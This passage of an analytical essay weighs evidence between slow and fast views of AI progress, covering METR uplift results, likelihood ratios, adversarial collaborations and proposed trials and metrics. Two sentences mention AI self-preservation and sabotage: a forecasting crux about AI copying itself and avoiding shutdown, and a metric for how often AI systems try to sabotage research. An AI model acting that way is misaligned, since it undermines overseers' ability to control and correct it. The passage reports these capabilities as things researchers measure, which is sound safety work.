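METR's result is some evidence against this argument. Narayanan warns against inferring faster progress from automation, but METR found faster progress on benchmarks while AI was still mostly assisting people. He could answer that a benchmark index is the kind of countable output he means. That answer would be less convincing if the newer models also proved much more useful in ordinary work.

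Research could also double in pace while humans remain a bottleneck. If people must still do part of the research, AI can speed up only the rest, and the overall gain can level off, as in the column where each rise is half the one before. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that achieving recursive self-improvement would make it more likely that they are wrong. Human researchers working faster with Claude's help does not count as recursive self-improvement.

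### The weight of a doubling

A real doubling would be somewhat surprising under both views. In their joint essay, both camps expected partial automation to speed up AI research before strong AGI, but not dramatically. Even Greenblatt had expected a much smaller speedup. Still, a doubling fits the fast view better, because that view depends on research as a whole accelerating at about this time.

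Suppose a true doubling by October 2026, mostly due to AI, had a 30% chance under the fast view and 10% under the slow view. If METR's finding were certain to be correct, the likelihood ratio would be 3. But METR might also have reported a doubling when AI's real effect was much smaller. If it would do so 10% of the time, and would detect a true doubling 70% of the time, the chance of its reporting a doubling is 28% under the fast view (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1) and 16% under the slow view (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1). The likelihood ratio is then 1.75, which would raise a reader's credence in the fast view from 50% to 64%.

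This effect is large enough to count as evidence, unlike most of the trial results, but it applies mainly to the first half of the fast view. It is only weak evidence about how long organizations outside the AI industry would take to reorganize around the same models.

The ratio also depends on how often METR would mistake a smaller effect for a doubling. If that rate is 25% instead of 10%, the ratio falls to 1.3, which is too close to 1 to matter. Publishing the redacted evidence could therefore considerably change how much weight the finding deserves, even if the estimate stayed at 2.

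A repeat measurement could help show whether the gains are growing or fading. If the pace had doubled again after October 2026, Anthropic would make another two years of progress, measured at the old rate, by about April 2027. If the gains were fading as in the slowest case, it would take until about August. The release of one unusually large model could hide a difference of only a few months, so METR would need several more models to tell the two paths apart.

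## Designing a trial whose result would separate the views

Neither camp assigned probabilities to the results of the workplace trials in advance, but the two could design a new study together and write down beforehand what each result would mean.

This is called adversarial collaboration, in which "opposing scientists jointly design decisive tests" (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people from 18 such projects, and 29 answered. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project, because the sides argued at length over methods, but thought the results were better. About a third reported that beliefs had changed, about a quarter said they had not, and the rest gave more complicated answers. One team learned that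 its own choice of analysis partly explained why its results contradicted the existing model. Everyone who answered had finished their project or nearly finished it, so the survey leaves out opponents who never agreed on a design.

A joint study may also produce no winner. Bowes and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial Collaboration on the Rigidity-of-the-Right, Rigidity-of-Extremes, or Symmetry*, ran two studies with 6,181 participants to test whether people on the political right, people at both extremes, or neither group are slowest to change their beliefs in response to evidence. The paper's subtitle, "The Answer Depends on the Question", summarizes the result. A trial of AI uplift could easily end the same way, with one answer for time per task and another for value.

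### An attempt on AI risk

The best-known adversarial collaboration on AI changed neither side's views much. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, describes eight weeks of discussion between 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public.

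Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

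The answer to a question can change a person's estimate a lot, even if the expected change is zero. In one of the institute's illustrations, a participant puts the risk at 25% and gives a question a 20% chance of being answered yes. A yes would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. Her average estimate afterwards is still 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7), because if she expected the answer to raise or lower her estimate on average, she should have changed it already. The institute similarly argues that if people knew of a question likely to bring their views much closer together, they would probably disagree less to begin with.

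Both groups thought AI would very probably surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (medians of 90% and 88%), but they disagreed about the danger that would follow. Near-term economic effects did not seem to be strong cruxes in that disagreement. This finding is less discouraging for the debate over how fast AI will change the economy, because employment or productivity in 2030 is relevant to that question even though it is weak evidence about the danger.

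### The promised metrics

Both camps ended their joint essay in Asterisk by promising to keep working on metrics that would distinguish the two futures they predict. A year later, they do not appear to have published any together.

Each side has kept using its own measures. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project invited readers to predict the year's benchmark scores, revenues, uplift and public opinion. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* uses uplift as one anchor for its forecasts and estimates that events are moving 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues) introduced CRUX, a group of 17 researchers who test AI on long, messy tasks. Its members differ in their expectations about AI, but none of them wrote *AI 2027*.

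A dispute on the newsletter Second Thoughts shows why the camps need to choose a measure in advance. By the AI Futures Project's earlier scoring, events were moving at 65% of the predicted pace overall, but uplift had reached only 17% of its predicted level. A critic argued that benchmarks and data centres accounted for most of the 65% figure. A member of the project replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Both points can be correct, and neither side had to concede because they had not agreed beforehand which number mattered most.

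### Writing down the odds

Suppose the two camps agree to measure how much AI changes the value of experienced programmers' work, expressed as the natural logarithm of the ratio of value with AI to value without it. A log of 0 means no change, 0.7 means the work is about twice as valuable, and −0.7 means about half as valuable. Each camp describes its forecast as a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation. The forecast numbers used here are invented, and neither camp has proposed them.

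| | Slow-diffusion side | Fast-transformation side |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2 (1.2 times the value) | 0.7 (2 times the value) |
| Spread | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The likelihood each side gives to a result x is proportional to

(1 ÷ spread) × e^(−(x − mean)² ÷ (2 × spread²))

For a result of 0.3, this gives 3.15 for the slow view and 1.45 for the fast view, a ratio of about 2 to 1 in favour of the slow view. For a result of 1.0, it gives 0.095 for the slow view and 1.67 for the fast view, a ratio of about 17 to 1 in favour of the fast view.

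Part of this asymmetry arises because 1.0 is 0.55 away from the midpoint between the two means (0.45), while 0.3 is only 0.15 away. The rest comes from the difference in spreads. A result of −0.1 is as far below the midpoint as 1.0 is above it, but favours the slow view by only 3.6 to 1. The fast side's wide forecast gave low results a fair probability, so a low result is only weak evidence against it. If both sides had chosen a spread of 0.3, results of −0.1 and 1.0 would each have given a ratio of about 21 to 1, the first for the slow view and the second for the fast view.

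With these forecasts, no result could favour the slow view by more than about 3.6 to 1, so its supporters might reasonably refuse such a test unless the fast side committed to a narrower range. If AI cut the value of the work by more than half, the ratio would favour the fast view, but only because that view's forecast is wider. The two sides should agree beforehand to treat such a result as a failure of both forecasts, or of the trial.

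The calculation so far assumes that the trial measures the effect exactly. If the trial has a standard error of 0.3, the spread of results each side expects grows to the square root of spread² + 0.3². The ratio for a result of 1.0 then falls from about 17 to 3.8, and the ratio for 0.3 falls from 2.2 to 1.7. A small trial could therefore do little to separate the views, even if its question is well chosen.

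### Tools, judges and concessions

The camps would also have to agree on which tools to test. To avoid testing an outdated model, they could specify the best one on sale when each round begins, along with a budget for using it and a minimum amount of practice. They would need to define the outcome just as precisely, including who pays for later repairs and how to count unfinished work.

A trial that measures the value of work, rather than the time it takes, needs someone to judge that value. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to do this. AI agents were given the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, $3,000 in AI model credits and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' own authors then graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the graders clearly rejected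 both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had drawn conclusions from small or artificial datasets, stuck with unpromising approaches and left more than half of the credits unspent.

These judges knew the questions far better than ordinary reviewers. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But the judges also knew that AI had produced the work, and may have preferred their own approach. They had spent months on the questions, so human researchers given six days might also have failed. Kapoor and Narayanan helped run the study, so a supporter of the fast view could object that one camp had designed the test.

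A joint version could deal with most of these objections. Both camps would choose the judges, who would read the agents' papers alongside papers by people who had worked on the same question with the same deadline and budget. An editor could put all the papers into a similar style so that the judges couldn't tell which ones the agents had written. The camps could leave the statistics to someone neutral, as one project in the survey by Isch and colleagues did.

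Finally, each side would state what it would concede after each result. The likelihood ratio gives a starting point. With the invented forecasts and a perfect measurement, a reader who is 80% confident in the slow view should become 81% confident in the fast view after a result of 1.0. Someone who is 80% confident in the fast view should fall to 65% after a result of 0.3. Each side could also make more specific concessions, such as moving a median date for strong AGI by two years or dropping the claim that a particular bottleneck will last. If no result would lead either side to concede anything, the trial isn't worth its cost.

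### Six ways to measure uplift

A joint trial of uplift would face the problem that undermined METR's second trial, in which many developers refused to work without AI or withheld tasks suited to it. In February 2026, METR listed six alternatives, each of which removes some biases and adds others.

| Design | Bias it reduces | Bias it adds or leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay | Refusals and withheld tasks | Long projects don't fit; people may be out of practice without AI |
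| Random assignment of whole developers | Withholding of particular tasks | More people refuse to join; estimates are less precise |
| Fixed tasks | Choice of tasks | Tasks may be unlike a developer's real work |
| Observation of ordinary work | Refusals and artificial rules | People choose when to use AI, and nobody sees the same work done without it |
| Questionnaires | Absence of people who refuse trials | People misjudge their own speed |
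| Evaluations of AI working alone | Differences between human participants | A score may not translate into useful work |

Short trials seem the best way to keep a comparison with unaided work. Someone who would refuse to give up AI for three months might agree to give it up for a week if paid well. But developers who have relied on agents for a year may be out of practice without them, which would exaggerate AI's benefit.

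Assigning each developer to work with or without AI for the whole trial makes the estimate less precise, because some programmers are much faster than others. Suppose 60 developers take part, half of them with AI, and the standard deviation of their usual speeds is 0.5 on the log scale. The standard error is then 0.5 × √(1/30 + 1/30), or 0.13, even if every task is equally hard. The 95% interval would run from 22% below the estimated time ratio to 29% above it. Halving the standard error would take 240 developers.

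Observation and questionnaires can include people who refuse every trial, but researchers need something to check the results against. For example, METR says that Claude Code writes about 4% of commits on GitHub, which measures use but not benefit. Researchers could run a short trial within a larger group of observed developers. If AI saved those in the trial half as much time as they reported, researchers could halve the savings reported by the rest of the group, but only if both groups exaggerate to the same extent.

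The most practical way to measure a trend may be to give everyone AI and randomly vary which model they get, as METR did in its November pilot. Repeating this each year with the old and new models would show how much each generation adds, and the gains could be multiplied to estimate the total. If three successive models each made people 1.5 times as fast as the one before, the total gain would be 1.5³, or about 3.4 times. However, errors would accumulate with each round, and the total would be meaningless if the tasks changed too much between rounds.

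### Metrics for automated AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that AI companies, governments and independent groups could use to track AI's effect on AI research. Several concern safety, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage research and which actions they may take without human approval. Others are directly relevant to the two views.

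One such trial would compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together on the same research tasks. If AI alone matched the mixed teams on a wide range of tasks, the result would be hard to explain on the slow-diffusion view. Chan and colleagues warn that the outcome would depend on which tasks the researchers chose and how skilled the people were. They rate such trials as only moderately feasible because experts are expensive.

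Another metric is compute efficiency, the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. If the amount needed used to fall to a third each year and now falls to a ninth, which is a third of a third, the company makes two years of its old progress in one. This metric partly separates better methods from bigger training runs, but a company could still find methods faster by running more experiments.

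Company records provide cheaper measures. They could show researchers' time shifting from writing code to checking it, spending shifting from staff to computing power, and more of that computing power going to running AI agents inside the company. All of these can change for reasons other than AI doing more of the research. If a company spends $1 billion on researchers and raises its computing spending from $3 billion to $9 billion, computing's share of the total goes from 75% to 90%, even if AI does no more of the research. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. They also suggest that companies report sensitive ones confidentially to governments, which could publish totals for the industry.

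### Four candidate quantities

The two views disagree about both how quickly AI improves and how quickly people put it to use, so no single measure covers both questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats them separately because progress could be fast in laboratories but slow in the economy.

| Quantity | Slow view expects | Fast view expects |
|---|---|---|
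| Uplift in value, measured repeatedly | Gains that level off as bottlenecks take over | Gains that keep growing until people add little |
| Whole jobs that AI completes unaided | A long tail of failures outside tidy tasks | Failures that mostly disappear within about a decade |
| Research output with computing power held fixed | Gains limited by the human part of the work | Gains that grow as AI takes over that part |
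| Time from capability to routine use | Long delays in most industries | Delays that shrink sharply after AI automates research |

Repeated uplift trials are the easiest to run, but the first few results would probably fit both views, because uplift could rise for several years as tools improve even if the slow-diffusion view is right. Each side would have to predict in advance how uplift will change over time, for instance whether it will grow more between the third and fourth annual trials than between the first and second.

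Completing whole jobs unaided is closer to what the fast view requires. In their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to publish a simple iPhone app. The agent succeeded after two errors, one of which needed human help. Building and submitting the app cost $25 of the roughly $1,000 spent, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had approved it. One success shows that the task is possible but doesn't give a success rate. The two camps could jointly give agents 50 paid jobs that freelancers had already completed and count how many results the clients would accept without repairs. A low score before 2029 would do little to separate the views, because both camps think AI may still fail at ordinary errands then. A high score on varied jobs would be more informative, because it is perhaps three times as likely under the fast view as under the slow one.

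The best test of AI research feedback is to measure research output with computing power held fixed. An AI company could form matched teams with equal staff and experiment budgets, and randomly give some its newest model and others last year's. After three months, judges who didn't know which model each team had used would assess the results. If the newer model's advantage grew from one year to the next, that would support the fast view. The company would have to slow some of its researchers to run the trial, and might refuse to publish the outcome. Methods that work in small experiments also sometimes fail in large training runs.

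Measuring the time from capability to routine use would test the slow view most directly. Researchers could list tasks such as checking a contract or reading a scan, then record when AI first met a standard set by practitioners and when it handled 10% and 50% of real cases. The 10% mark would give an earlier result, since widespread use could take decades. If AI took four years to reach 10% of cases on tasks where it met the standard in 2024, but one year on tasks where it met the standard in 2027, diffusion would be speeding up. Both sides would have to agree on the standard beforehand. Otherwise, proponents of the slow view could respond to any quick adoption by saying that AI had been capable for longer than people thought.

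A trial would be more useful if it measured both research output, which tests the fast view's starting point, and the delay before AI is in routine use, which tests the slow view's main claim. The two sides would need to decide in advance how to interpret a split result. If research sped up fivefold while hospitals and law firms adopted AI no faster, the fast side could say that the wider transformation was about to begin, and the slow side could say that the bottlenecks it predicted were still limiting adoption. Each side should therefore write down how many years this could continue before it would change its mind.
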